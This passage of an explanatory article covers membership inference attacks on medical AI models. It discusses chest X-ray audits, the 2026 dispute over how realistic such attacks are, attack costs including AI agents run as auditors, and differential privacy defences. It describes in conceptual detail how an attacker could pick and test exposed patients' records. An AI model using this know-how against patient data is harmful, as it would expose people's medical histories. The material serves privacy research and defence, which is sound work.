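| RAD-DINO, larger | 0.907 | 0.913 |

Leakage stayed the same or rose very slightly. The test is more convincing for the linear heads, although they had only one run, because LEACE removes only the information that a linear method can recover. A small neural network could still recover sex from RAD-DINO's altered output with an AUC of 0.994. The larger heads are also small neural networks, so they could in principle have kept using that information.

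Erasure made some diagnoses fairer. Askari and Golnari measured how often a model wrongly gave "no finding" for X-rays that did show one. With BiomedCLIP and the larger head, this error rate was 16.7 percentage points higher for patients under 40 than for the largest age group, and erasure cut the gap to 5.4 points. With RAD-DINO, the gap fell from 13.6 to 10.1 points. The gap between Black and white patients also narrowed with BiomedCLIP, from 9.5 to 4.4 points, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out no change. The error rate for patients aged 80 and over went from slightly below the largest group's to slightly above it.

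In TUM's statement, Rückert calls the extra privacy risk for minorities especially serious because some medical models are also less accurate for them. Askari and Golnari suggest that the patients most exposed to attack are not necessarily the ones models underdiagnose. They could not check this for individual patients, because they measured exposure on patients in the audit and underdiagnosis on a separate set of test patients. Their stronger result is that a hospital can't assume fixing one problem will fix the other.

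Methods designed to make predictions fairer don't reliably reduce exposure either. Suleymanov and colleagues tested five of them. The method that worked best for random forests performed poorly on simpler models, and the smallest subgroups remained the most exposed with every method. Overall accuracy usually changed by no more than three percentage points, but accuracy for individual subgroups changed by as much as 33 points.

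### A patient's worst record

The CheXpert patients in the audit averaged about three X-rays each, and some had many more. Patients with many images looked far more exposed by Askari and Golnari's main score, which counts only a patient's most exposed X-ray. The number of images explained 19% to 33% of the differences between patients, beyond what the other factors explained.

Much of this comes from taking the maximum AUC across a patient's X-rays. With 100 models on each side, an X-ray that leaks nothing has about a 2.5% chance of an AUC above 0.58 from noise. If a patient has ten such X-rays and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one exceeds 0.58 is about 22%. Real differences between images have the same effect, because a patient with ten X-rays has ten chances of having one that is unusually easy to detect.

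When Askari and Golnari scored each patient by the average of their X-rays or by one chosen at random, the number of images explained no more than 4% of the variation in most cases. The exception was the linear head on RAD-DINO, where it explained 14.3% with the average and 10.8% with the random X-ray. Something other than taking the maximum must contribute to that result. Several similar X-rays of the same person may reinforce each other in training, since a patient's images are either all in the training data or all left out.

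The right score depends on the attacker. The score for a randomly chosen X-ray is the better guide for someone who has stolen a single scan, because they can't choose which scan they get. Someone with a patient's whole file can use reference models to find the X-ray that is easiest to detect and attack that one. A long file helps this attacker, though noise still makes the worst record look easier to detect than it is.

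Scoring patients by their worst record can also distort comparisons between groups. Cancer patients have frequent scans, so this would rank them higher even if each of their scans leaked no more than anyone else's. The emergency department figures should not have this problem if they count records instead of patients, as Digital Health Insights describes.

### Unusual scans

After Askari and Golnari accounted for the number of images, the clearest remaining pattern was that atypical patients were more exposed. The number of findings on a patient's X-rays explained up to 12.4% of the differences in exposure. Rare findings, meaning those on fewer than 5% of X-rays, and a lack of similar patients in the data explained up to 6.4%. Support devices visible in the image, such as tubes, explained at most 2.1%, and demographic encoding explained almost nothing.

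The researchers averaged the encoder's output over each patient's X-rays and measured how far that average was from those of the ten nearest other patients. A patient far from all ten has few similar patients in the data. This fits Feldman's argument that a model must memorise one-off cases, and Carlini and colleagues' finding that the images least like the rest of the data were the easiest to detect.

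Together, these factors explained only 7% to 30% of the differences between patients when Askari and Golnari used the average or the random X-ray. A hospital that looked only for rare diseases and crowded X-rays would therefore miss many of its exposed patients, and would have to run the audit to find them.

Wrong labels may account for some of the rest. Carlini and colleagues found that deliberately mislabelled photographs were the most exposed. Askari and Golnari examined uncertain labels as a factor, but not mistaken ones. If the same is true of X-rays, a patient with an ordinary scan could be highly exposed because the scan was mislabelled.

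In *Rare, Distinctive, Memorized*, Parampottupadam, Sav and colleagues tested large medical models that they had trained further on patient data. They compared a model's loss on a test image with and without that image in the training data, separately for each class of image. Every combination of model and dataset showed some memorisation, but the rarest class was not the most memorised. One plausible reason is that rare images are not necessarily distinctive. Images of a rare condition can closely resemble one another, so that a model learns the pattern from a few examples, while a common diagnosis can include patients who look unlike anyone else.

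### How much is due to group size

According to Askari and Golnari, group size partly explains the over-representation that Knolle and colleagues found. If group size were the whole explanation, a Black patient would be at greater risk in a dataset with few Black patients and at no extra risk in one where most patients were Black. The rest of the over-representation could come from illness, the number of findings or how a hospital examined its patients, all of which can differ between groups for social reasons. To separate these causes, an auditor would have to compare patients from different groups whose scans were equally unusual.

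Askari and Golnari come closest to such a comparison, but they compared encoding strength rather than membership of a group. They had race labels only for CheXpert, and the labels were broad categories that spread Hispanic patients across the other groups. They did not look at combinations such as older Black women, who may be rare in a dataset even if older patients, Black patients and women are each common. Because they trained only small heads, their findings may not hold where a hospital trains the whole network on its patients.

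Knolle and colleagues ran no subgroup analysis in their September follow-up, so it is also unclear whether the group differences extend to memorisation bias, the effect of a patient's old records on predictions about their later ones. The pattern could differ because memorisation bias also depends on how closely a patient's later records resemble the earlier ones. A patient with an unusual but stable anatomy might be affected for decades, while one with a rare infection that cleared up might not.

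Group size affects how hospitals should recruit patients. Digital Health Insights describes a conflict between medical AI's need for more data from under-represented groups and the greater risk to the patients who contribute it. If exposure falls as a group grows, the conflict is greatest for the first people to join and eases as others follow. Suleymanov and colleagues tried enlarging smaller groups with synthetic records. This worked well on two of their datasets but not consistently on the others, perhaps because synthetic records that closely resemble existing ones add little new information. Recruiting real patients might work better.

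## The 2026 dispute over whether these attacks threaten real patients

Three months before the *Nature* study, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer argued in a review that membership inference is a weak threat under realistic conditions. They concluded that developers who defend against it may be sacrificing accuracy unnecessarily. Rückert, a senior author of the *Nature* study, calls the same kind of risk intolerable. The two groups partly disagree about the facts, but they also use different standards. Jebreel and colleagues judge the threat by whether an attacker could be practically certain about a person, while Knolle and colleagues, who wrote the *Nature* study, look for any patient who is much more exposed than the average suggests.

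### Five conditions

Jebreel and colleagues set five conditions that an attack must meet together to count as a real threat. They checked 13 well-known attacks against these conditions, using 61 published experiments that each paired one attack with one dataset.

| Condition | What it requires | How many met it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive disclosure | Training data covering a whole population, no matching records with different sensitive values, and an attacker with plausible knowledge | No dataset covered a whole population |
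| Model not overfitted | Training accuracy no more than 10 percentage points above test accuracy | 10 of the 37 experiments with enough data |
| Competitive model | Test accuracy within 5% of the best published result | 12 of the 50 experiments with enough data |
| Reliable inference | Almost no false positives, and at least 95% of flags correct if 10% of candidates are members | 16 of 61 experiments |
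| Affordable cost | No more than one extra model to train, and a fairly simple decision rule | 5 of 13 attacks |

No attack met all of the last four conditions. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because most of the failures were due to the models researchers chose to attack. In its CIFAR-10 experiment, LiRA met the overfitting and reliability conditions but not the competitiveness condition, because its target model classified 90% of new images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best published model. The experiment doesn't show how LiRA would perform against a better model.

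The review also includes only three medical datasets (the Texas hospital stays and two small collections on hepatitis and cancer), none of which contains medical images. One attack on the hepatitis records produced no false positives, but it identified only one patient.

### LiRA against better-trained models

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, which the same three researchers wrote with Mona Khalil, tests the argument more directly. Their attacker is strong, with 256 reference models and data from the same source as the target's, but has to choose the cut-off using the reference models alone, since an outsider can't tune it on the target's members.

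The team attacked three versions of a CIFAR-10 model. The first copied the original LiRA experiments. The second added standard protections against overfitting, such as randomly altering the training images and switching off random parts of the network during training. The third had similar protections and started from a network already trained on a large collection of photographs (transfer learning). The table shows the results at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

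| Target model | Test accuracy | Members caught | Flags correct if 10% are members | Flags correct if 1% are members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup | 93.6% | 10.2% | 92% | 51% |
| More protection against overfitting | 94.1% | 2.8% | 73% | 22% |
| Protection and transfer learning | 97.0% | 0.6% | 37% | 5% |

The model that leaked least was also the most accurate, so at least on these photographs, better training reduced leakage without reducing accuracy. A much stricter cut-off, aimed at one false positive in 100,000, made the attack's flags more reliable. If 10% of candidates were members, 99%, 91% and 71% of flags were correct. But at that cut-off the attack found only 4.0%, 0.2% and 0.08% of members.

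The best evidence for the sceptical view is that LiRA failed the reliability condition against the third model, which meets the review's conditions on overfitting and competitiveness. But the verdict depends on the exact thresholds. Against the second model, a variant of LiRA that uses one estimate of spread for all images was right 97% of the time at the strict cut-off, which meets the reliability condition. That model misses the competitiveness condition by less than half a percentage point.

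The overfitting condition has a bigger problem, because a hospital that checked only the gap in accuracy between training and new images could approve a leaky model. The original model classified 99.9% of its training images and 93.6% of new ones correctly, a gap of 6.3 points, so it would not count as overfitted under the review's definition. Yet its average loss was 71 times as high on new images as on training images, and it leaked the most. The researchers found that this ratio tracked LiRA's success across 41 configurations, and they recommend that developers report it.

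Transfer learning doesn't guarantee protection either. Askari and Golnari also used it in their chest X-ray audit, training small heads on existing encoders. With DINOv2, an encoder built for general images, the attack on the larger head still identified 5.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* acknowledges that standard protections may fail when data are scarce, when some classes are much rarer than others, or when training data and other data come from different places or periods. All three conditions are common in medicine, particularly for rare diseases. Its experiments used photographs, traffic signs and shopping records, so the results show what careful training can achieve rather than how much hospital models leak.

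### How often a flag is right

How often a flag is right depends partly on *p*, the share of members among the people under test. The proportion of flags that are correct, called the precision, is

precision = *p*·TPR / (*p*·TPR + (1 − *p*)·FPR)

where TPR is the true-positive rate and FPR is the false-positive rate.

The leakiest chest X-ray model in Askari and Golnari's audit had a true-positive rate of 12.4% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 are members. The attack flags 124 members and 9 of the 9,000 non-members, so 124 of 133 flags, or 93%, are correct. If only 100 of the 10,000 are members, it flags about 12 members and 10 non-members, and 56% of its flags are correct.

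These rates are averages over all patients. For a patient whose two score distributions are three standard deviations apart, like Patient R in the earlier example, the attack has a true-positive rate of about 46% at the same false-positive rate.

| Share of candidates who are members | Precision using the average rates | Precision for a patient three standard deviations apart |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 99.8% |
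| 10% | 93% | 98% |
| 1% | 56% | 82% |
| 0.1% | 11% | 32% |

To reach 95% precision when 10% of candidates are members, an attack needs a true-positive rate at least 171 times its false-positive rate, because the odds of being right must be 19 to 1 and the starting odds are 1 to 9. The average attack on the X-ray model falls short with a ratio of 124, but the attack on the exposed patient has a ratio of about 460. An auditor who applied the reliability condition only to the average would therefore clear the model even though attacks on some of its patients meet that condition.

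An attacker can also choose a stricter cut-off. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, the attack would still catch the exposed patient about 10% of the time, and 99% of flagged candidates would be members even if only 1% of all candidates were. In practice, it is hard to set a cut-off that precisely from a few hundred models. When *Revisiting* aimed for 0.001% against its second model, the actual false-positive rate averaged 0.033%. At that rate, the share of flagged candidates who were members would fall from 99% to about 76%.

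Jälkö and colleagues also showed that a single cut-off for everyone produces different false-positive rates for different records. Suppose an attacker flags anyone whose likelihood ratio exceeds 100. If the two distributions are normal and lie three standard deviations apart, a non-member's record will trigger a false alarm in about one in 800 models, compared with about one in six million if they lie one standard deviation apart. The patients most at risk of a false accusation are therefore non-members with fairly unusual records. Setting a separate cut-off for each record avoids this disparity.

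The value of *p* depends on what the attacker already knows. It may be well below 1% for a random resident of the region, but could be 50% for someone known to have been treated at the hospital that supplied the data. However, the facts that raise *p* can also reveal what the attacker wants to learn. For example, an attacker who knows that someone was a patient at a cancer centre has little need to attack the centre's immunotherapy model.

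An attacker with a large batch of records would also find few people. Suppose someone steals 10,000 blood tests, 1% of which belong to members, and 1% of all patients are as exposed as Patient R. The batch would contain one exposed member on average, and the attack would identify that person about half the time. If one patient in ten were that exposed, the attacker could expect to find four or five members and get one false alarm. The attacker can tell in advance which records are worth testing by using the reference models to measure how far apart the two distributions are.

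### Different records on each run

*Revisiting* also tested whether LiRA flags the same records each time. It repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times with the same settings but different random seeds, training 256 models in each run and using each one as the target in turn. An image counted as flagged in a run if the attack identified it as training data for at least one of the 128 models trained on it. At a target false-positive rate of 0.001%, an average run flagged about 1,550 of the 50,000 images.

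Any two runs of the attack agreed on about half of the images that either had flagged. Over all 12 runs, the attack flagged 4,833 different images at least once, but only 367 (7.6%) every time. Jebreel and colleagues cite this poor reproducibility as a reason to distrust individual flags.

The 7.6% figure overstates the disagreement because agreement across all 12 runs is a very strict requirement. An image with a 90% chance of being flagged in each run would be flagged in all 12 only 28% of the time. An image caught in just one of 128 models also counted the same as one caught in every model, so many of the flagged images were borderline.

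Rankings of all the images by vulnerability were much steadier, with an average correlation of about 0.83 between runs. Two runs shared, on average, 330 of the 500 images in their top 1%. About 70% of the images that dropped out of the top 1% in another run were still in that run's top 3%.

In a stricter test, the researchers looked for images that the attack correctly identified in at least half of the models trained on them, with no false positives in models trained without them. 401 images met this standard in at least one of the 12 runs, but none met it in all of them. A hospital therefore can't run one audit, remove the patients it ranks as most vulnerable, and assume that the next model will be safe for everyone else.

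A hospital deploys one model, and if that model reveals that a patient's data was used to train it, the patient is exposed even if another training run might not have revealed this. The researchers accept this, writing that the instability "does not imply the absence of risk for a fixed deployed model". A patient-level AUC like those in the *Nature* study describes a patient's exposure over many possible models, so the exposure in the one actually deployed could be higher or lower.

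In *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drew nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar finding. They repeated the attack on the same target model with different random numbers and also compared different attack methods. Each version found different members. An attacker can therefore combine several versions, which in their CIFAR-10 experiments raised the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% to five times that of the best single attack. An auditor who tries one attack once may underestimate the risk. The *Revisiting* team objects that combining attacks takes too much computing power for large models.

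Retraining can also help the attacker. If a developer releases a new version every year and keeps the same patients in the training data, the attacker can test each record against every version. If five versions were independent, averaging their scores would widen a gap of three standard deviations to 6.7, enough to detect almost every member. Real versions would share most of their training data, so the gain would be smaller.

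### Must the training data cover everyone?

The condition on sensitive disclosure is the most important in the review, because it would rule out a threat no matter how good the attack was. Jebreel and colleagues argue that an attacker can learn a person's hidden attribute with certainty only if the training data cover the whole population. Otherwise, the record that matches what the attacker knows might belong to somebody else. But if the data do cover everyone, the attacker already knows that the person is in them. Jebreel and colleagues call this the membership paradox.

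The argument holds when the attacker knows only a few common facts, such as age, sex and postcode, because several people may match and any of them could be the one in the training data. In the *Nature* study, however, the attacker has the patient's actual record. No two people share an X-ray or a long list of precise blood values, so a match can only be that patient, whether or not the data covers the whole population.

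The paradox also means that no attack can satisfy the framework, because an attack fails the first condition if the data are incomplete and reveals nothing new if they are complete. Jebreel and colleagues leave out the first condition when they count the attacks that meet all the others, which makes their practical results more useful than the paradox.

They also recognise an exception to the paradox. If everyone in the training data shares a sensitive trait, such as attending an addiction clinic, revealing that someone is in the data can be enough to violate their privacy. Glocker makes the same point in Ntumba's account.

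Such a dataset does not need to be complete. Suppose, for example, that 5,000 of a region's 100,000 residents have had cancer, and that data from 1,000 of those patients was used to train an immunotherapy model. An attacker tests a resident whose score distributions lie three standard deviations apart, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Before the test, the resident has a 5% chance of having had cancer. If the attack flags them, there is an 82% chance that they were in the training data. If they were not, there is still a 4% chance that they have had cancer, so the total chance that a flagged resident has had cancer is about 83%.

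If the attack does not flag someone, the chance that they had cancer falls only from 5% to 4.6%, because most cancer patients were never in the training data. An attacker would need complete data to rule out cancer, but can come close to establishing that someone had it with data on a fifth of the patients. The attack substantially changes the attacker's beliefs, so it is a disclosure by Jebreel and colleagues' own test.

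Tonekaboni and colleagues take a position between the two sides. They write that detecting a patient's membership in the training data does not by itself show a privacy risk, especially if the data were de-identified, but that it can reveal where the person received care. Their test depends on what information the attacker had to supply. A model fails if the information that exposes membership also identifies one person, as a diagnosis unique to that patient would. Models that memorise unusual patients are more likely to fail, because those patients are easier both to detect and to recognise from their records.

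### What an insurer could do with a probability

Jebreel and colleagues want at least 95% precision because a person can plausibly deny an accusation based on a lower figure. This standard is sensible for public claims about someone, but it offers less protection against decisions made in private.

Knolle's insurance example, in TUM's statement, involves a former cancer patient who let researchers use their data. Years later, with no sign of the cancer returning, the patient applies for private supplementary insurance. The applicant may never learn why the premium is higher, and so has no chance to deny anything.

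An insurer sets prices by expected cost, so it does not need certainty. Suppose a former cancer patient costs €2,000 more per year than other customers. The expected extra cost is €100 for a customer with a 5% chance of past cancer and about €1,660 for one with an 83% chance. Even with the average rates from the chest X-ray model, a flag would raise the chance to 57% and the expected extra cost to about €1,150.

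Low precision does not remove the harm either. At 83% precision, 17 of every 100 people flagged have never had cancer, and they would pay the higher premium too. The sceptics accept part of this point, writing in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* that moderate precision may still give an attacker targets for further investigation.

The scenario is hypothetical, and its weakest step is obtaining the blood test. Knolle and colleagues found in September that a model trained on a patient's old records usually reveals little about later ones, so an ordinary test from the family doctor would probably not work. The attacker would need the test taken around the time of treatment, but anyone who stole it from the cancer centre would probably find the diagnosis in the same file. The attack makes more sense if the test is stored apart from the diagnosis, for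 example at a laboratory that analyses samples for many clinics.

### What an attack costs

Jebreel and colleagues rate an attack as expensive if it needs two or more extra models. LiRA needs 32 to 256, which they call "unaffordable in most realistic scenarios". They reason that an attacker is unlikely to spend more than the developer spent on training the target model.

Their own experiments suggest otherwise for small models. In the *Revisiting* study, training 256 reference models for CIFAR-10 took about 29 hours on a single gaming graphics card. That is 256 times the computation needed to train the target, but each model took only about seven minutes. Whether an attacker can afford this depends on the total cost and the value of the information, much more than on how that cost compares with the developer's. The cost would be much higher for large networks that process full-size X-rays.

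The lighter version of LiRA, which uses only models trained without the record, may be a poorer substitute for the full attack than Carlini and colleagues found. In the *Revisiting* experiments, it identified 3.3% of the members of the original CIFAR-10 model's training set at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 10.3% for the full attack. Against the model with transfer learning, it did no better than guessing. An attacker facing a well-trained model would therefore need the full version, which takes more computation.

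Attackers need less skill than they used to. In June 2026, Eniolade tested AI agents as security auditors on six clinical models, three for diagnosing breast tumours and three for predicting deaths in intensive care. He published the test in July. The 54 audits cost about $47 in total. GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, cost about 44 cents per audit and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 67 cents. Claude took roughly 25 minutes to audit all six models. Unlike those two, the older GPT-4o completed only 11 of its 18 audits, mostly because it stopped before saving its results.

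The agents had considerable help from instructions that described each attack step by step and from the target's training data, which let them check their guesses against the true answers. Eniolade also tested only simple models, random forests and logistic regressions, which are quick to train. The agents worked on a virtual machine with two processors and 4 GB of memory.

The membership attack in these audits was also an old one, modelled on the work of Shokri and colleagues. Eniolade converted its accuracy, *a*, into a resistance score of 1 − 2(*a* − 0.5), where 1 means the attack did no better than guessing. The six models scored between 0.965 and 1.000, so the attack was right at most 52% of the time. One model was rated fit for production overall. But an average over a few hundred records could easily miss a handful of highly exposed patients, and Eniolade acknowledges that this type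 of attack may understate the leakage. A hospital that relied on such an audit, which costs less than a dollar, might therefore be falsely reassured.

The same agents could probably run LiRA, since fitting two normal curves to each record is no harder to program than the tests they completed. Programming skill and computing power would then be little barrier to attacking a small model that uses blood tests, but the attacker would still need similar patient data to train the reference models. Eniolade's intensive care data came from MIMIC-IV, which is open only to approved researchers, and Jebreel and colleagues note that false positives rise when the attacker's data differ from the target's. This favours attackers who already work with patient data, such as hospital staff, researchers and companies that build competing models.

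## Defences: noise in training, restricted access and simpler models

Ntumba lists differential privacy among the safeguards that the *Nature* team recommends. This training method puts a proven limit on the success of any membership inference attack. The developer sets the limit, and a lower one usually makes the model less accurate. The loss of accuracy has been small for some large chest X-ray collections and severe for some small datasets. Restricting access, returning less detailed answers and training smaller models are easier to adopt, but none of them offers a comparable guarantee.

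### A limit on one record's influence

Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the records, so the same data can produce many slightly different models. Differential privacy limits how much a single record can change the odds of each outcome. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine*, define it using two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one record. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for every set O of possible finished models,

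Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

The first parameter, ε (epsilon), is the privacy budget. One record can multiply the chance of any outcome by at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 for ε = 1 and 2,981 for ε = 8. The second, δ (delta), is a small allowance for outcomes that break this limit. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend keeping δ at or below 1/*n* for a dataset of *n* records. Even δ = 1/*n* would allow a procedure that publishes one randomly chosen patient's record in full.

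The guarantee holds even if the attacker has the model's parameters and other information about the patient, and it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### Where the noise goes

The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. It changes ordinary training as follows:

1. Draw a random batch of records.
2. For each record, compute the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the parameter change that would reduce the loss on that record fastest.
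3. If the gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, shrink it to length C. This is known as clipping.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise from a normal (Gaussian) distribution to the total for every parameter. The noise has a standard deviation of σC, where σ is a multiplier that the developer chooses.
5. Divide by the batch size and adjust the parameters.
6. Add the step's privacy loss to a running total, and stop before the total exceeds the budget.

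Suppose C and σ are both 1, an ordinary X-ray has a gradient of length 0.4 and an unusual one has a gradient of length 5. Clipping leaves the first gradient unchanged and shortens the second to length 1. The noise in any one direction is then about as large as the most that a single X-ray can contribute. The gradients of 1,000 X-rays that share a pattern can still add up to several hundred, so the model learns the pattern despite the noise.

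DP-SGD adds noise to every update to the model and leaves the X-rays unchanged. Some press accounts get this wrong. Physics World says the noise goes in "alongside the data", and TUM quotes Kaissis as saying that the method makes small modifications to the training data that do not affect the model's calculations. Ntumba correctly says the noise is introduced during training.

Developers can instead add noise to the records themselves, but Mohammadi and colleagues report that this has failed against some sophisticated attacks. Another alternative, PATE, trains separate "teacher" models on separate groups of patients, so each patient can affect only one teacher. The teachers vote on the labels of public records, the developer adds noise to the vote counts, and the final model learns from the noisy results.

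Small datasets need more noise for the same privacy guarantee. In the accounting method that Ziller, Mueller and colleagues used in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, the privacy loss of each step is roughly proportional to (*q*/σ)², where *q* is the share of the dataset in each batch and σ sets the amount of noise. If the batch size and the number of passes through the data stay fixed, a dataset a tenth as large needs a tenth as many steps, but each step adds 100 times as much privacy loss. The total loss is then ten times higher, so σ must rise by a factor of about 3.2.

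### What a given ε rules out

The ceiling on attacks follows directly from the definition. Let D include the patient's record and D′ leave it out, and let O be all the finished models that would lead the attacker to declare the patient a member. The chance of getting such a model with the record is the true-positive rate (TPR), and the chance without it is the false-positive rate (FPR). Therefore

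TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

Applying the definition with the two datasets swapped, to the models that would lead the attacker to declare a non-member, gives a second limit:

TPR ≤ 1 − e^−ε × (1 − FPR − δ)

The second limit matters only when ε is large. The table ignores δ and uses the lower limit. Its last column shows how far a flag could raise the attacker's estimated probability that someone is a member, starting from 1%.

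| ε | Highest TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | Highest AUC for one record | Highest estimate after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.73 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 0.95 | 17% |
| 6 | 40% | 0.998 | 80% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.9997 | 97% |

With ε = 1, no attack could detect even Patient R's X-ray more than 0.27% of the time at this false-positive rate, compared with 46% for the undefended model in the earlier example. With ε = 8, the first formula gives a maximum true-positive rate of 298%, which is no limit, and the second gives 99.97%. Setting ε to 8 still restricts an attacker who wants to be almost certain, because at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 the true-positive rate cannot exceed about 3%.

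The critics' standard for a reliable attack requires a true-positive rate at least 171 times the false-positive rate. If δ is ignored, no attack can meet this standard for any patient when ε is below about 5.1.

These are worst cases, and real attacks usually fall well short of them. But an auditor can use the formula in reverse to check a developer's claim. For the leakiest chest X-ray model in Askari and Golnari's audit, that ratio was 124. If a developer claimed that such a model had an ε of 3, which permits a ratio of only about 20, the claim would be wrong.

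### One X-ray or one patient

The guarantee covers whatever the developer counts as one record. If each X-ray is a record, removing a patient with *k* X-rays means removing *k* records. Each removal can change the odds by a factor of up to e^ε, so the patient's guarantee weakens from ε to *k*ε. With ε = 1 per image, a patient with four images has ε = 4, and the cap on an attack's true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% rises from 0.27% to 5.5%. For a patient with ten images, there is no useful cap.

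This affects even careful recent work. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) trained X-ray models with a guarantee for each image. In one of their five collections, which came mostly from intensive care in Aachen, patients averaged 3.6 images each. Ziller and colleagues also gave guarantees per image. They could not calculate per-patient guarantees for their largest dataset because it does not record which images belong to the same person.

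To protect patients, the developer has to sample all of a patient's images together and clip their combined gradient. Someone with ten X-rays then has no more influence than someone with one, so the model learns less from the additional images. Knolle told Physics World that differential privacy limits the risk to "any individual in this dataset", which is true only if the developer takes this step.

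### Very large budgets in 2024

In a study published in 2024, Ziller and colleagues trained models at several budgets on three datasets: RadImageNet, a large collection of several kinds of scan; HAM10000, with 10,015 skin images; and a small set of liver scans. The scores for the first two are correlations between predictions and correct labels, where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The liver scores measure how much the model's outline of the organ or tumour overlaps with the correct one.

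| ε | RadImageNet | Skin images | Liver outline | Liver tumour outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 15.6% | 42.8% | 1.0% |
| 8 | 68.8% | 37.5% | 74.7% | 3.0% |
| 32 for RadImageNet, 20 for the others | 70.0% | 42.8% | 79.1% | 5.6% |
| 10¹² for RadImageNet, 10⁹ for the others | 70.8% | 52.0% | 91.2% | 29.7% |
| No privacy | 71.8% | 51.7% | 91.6% | 28.4% |

At ε = 1, the RadImageNet model kept 90% of its score, while the skin model did little better than guessing and the liver model almost completely failed to find tumours. Ziller and colleagues saw no suitable public medical images to start from, so they trained every model from scratch, which makes private training harder.

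Ziller and colleagues' main finding was that training with a privacy budget of a billion or more barely reduced accuracy and still stopped image reconstruction. The attacker controlled the network's design and the training settings. By the team's measure, the attack recovered every image without noise and none with the tiny amount of noise used at these budgets. This result is experimental. The mathematical limit at such budgets still allows full reconstruction, and the team warns that future attacks could come closer to it.

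Such budgets give no guarantee against membership inference. Ziller and colleagues accepted this because they considered an attack by someone who already has the patient's record "of very low practical relevance". Rückert and Kaissis were both on that team, and two years later they were the senior authors on the *Nature* study. Rückert describes its results as showing an intolerable risk from that same type of attack. A hospital that followed the 2024 advice would have good practical protection against reconstruction, but no proven protection against the attack in the 2026 study.

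A little noise might still make membership inference harder in practice. The formal guarantee at ε = 100 is meaningless, but in Pareja Monturiol and colleagues' experiments with immunotherapy models, logistic regressions trained at that level leaked slightly less than unprotected ones. The two versions used different training methods, so the noise may not explain the whole difference.

### Accuracy in later studies

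Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed 74 studies of private training in medicine, published up to March 2025. The loss in performance varied greatly with the type of data. In one study of chest X-rays, the diagnostic AUC fell from 0.897 to 0.874 at ε = 7.9 and to 0.840 at ε = 0.5. Accuracy at detecting disorders from speech fell from 99.1% to 88.3% at ε = 0.9. Accuracy on skin images fell from 69.1% to 61.2% at ε = 10 and to 43% at ε = 3. But one study that tested chest X-ray models at other hospitals found almost no loss, even at an ε of about 1.

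Results from Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues help explain why the loss in diagnostic performance varies. They used 591,884 chest X-rays from five collections in four countries and trained the same network from five different starting points. The table shows the diagnostic AUC averaged over the five collections.

| Starting point | No privacy | ε up to 9 | ε up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.639 | 0.529 | 0.521 |
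| Labelled everyday photographs | 0.846 | 0.726 | 0.668 |
| Unlabelled web images | 0.857 | 0.754 | 0.732 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.871 | 0.830 | 0.821 |
| Chest X-rays, with private pretraining | 0.844 | 0.779 | 0.772 |

A network already trained on X-rays has less to learn from the hospital's patients, so the noise disrupts its training less. The benefit was greatest for the smallest collection, which had 12,000 training images. On that collection, at ε up to 1, the network that started from labelled photographs fell from 0.885 to 0.594, while the one that started from X-rays fell from 0.943 to 0.905.

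DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter it trains, so the team also tried training fewer of them. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original network unchanged and trains small additions to it. At the strictest privacy budget, this reduced the loss further, from 3.8 to 1.8 percentage points on the smallest collection and from 5.5 to 2.5 on CheXpert.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained the best starting point on 153,255 X-rays of other patients, taken from MIMIC-CXR, and the hospital's privacy guarantee does not cover those patients. When the team made this first stage of training private too, the final models lost about another 5 percentage points. Even then, the first stage's ε was 7.93 per image, too high to give the MIMIC patients a useful cap at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

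### Is accuracy preserved?

Physics World reports that differential privacy maintains a model's diagnostic accuracy. Jebreel and colleagues argue that the noise needed for meaningful protection makes models less useful, and that overrating membership inference leads developers to use defences that are too strong.

The evidence on accuracy fits the critics' view better. In the 2026 X-ray study, at ε up to 1, AUC fell by 5 percentage points with ordinary training of the whole network, even from the best starting point. Averaged over the five labels, the models missed about three more cases per 100 positives (the share caught fell from 81.0% to 77.9%) and raised about six more false alarms per 100 negatives (the share correctly cleared fell from 78.1% to 72.1%).

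A hospital with a large X-ray archive might reasonably use low-rank adaptation and accept a loss of about 2 points for a strong privacy guarantee. The evidence is much less encouraging for skin images, tumour outlines and small datasets. Accuracy usually holds up better with privacy budgets (ε) around 8 or 10, but those budgets allow a nearly perfect attack at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A claim that a model is both private and accurate therefore means little without the value of ε and the unit it protects.

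### Costs for small groups

Differential privacy sets the same limit on how much any record can influence a model, however unusual the record is. Patients at high risk need this limit, but it also restricts what the model can learn from them. In the earlier example of memorisation, training on an unusual record raised the model's chance of getting its label right from 25% to 95%. With ε = 1, that chance could not rise above 68%. The model will probably also do worse on later patients with the same rare presentation.

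The restriction eases as a group grows. If ε is 1 for each patient, ten similar patients can together change the odds by a factor of up to e^10, so the model can learn what they have in common without relying on any one of them. Recruiting more patients from a small group could therefore improve accuracy for that group without weakening anyone's privacy guarantee.

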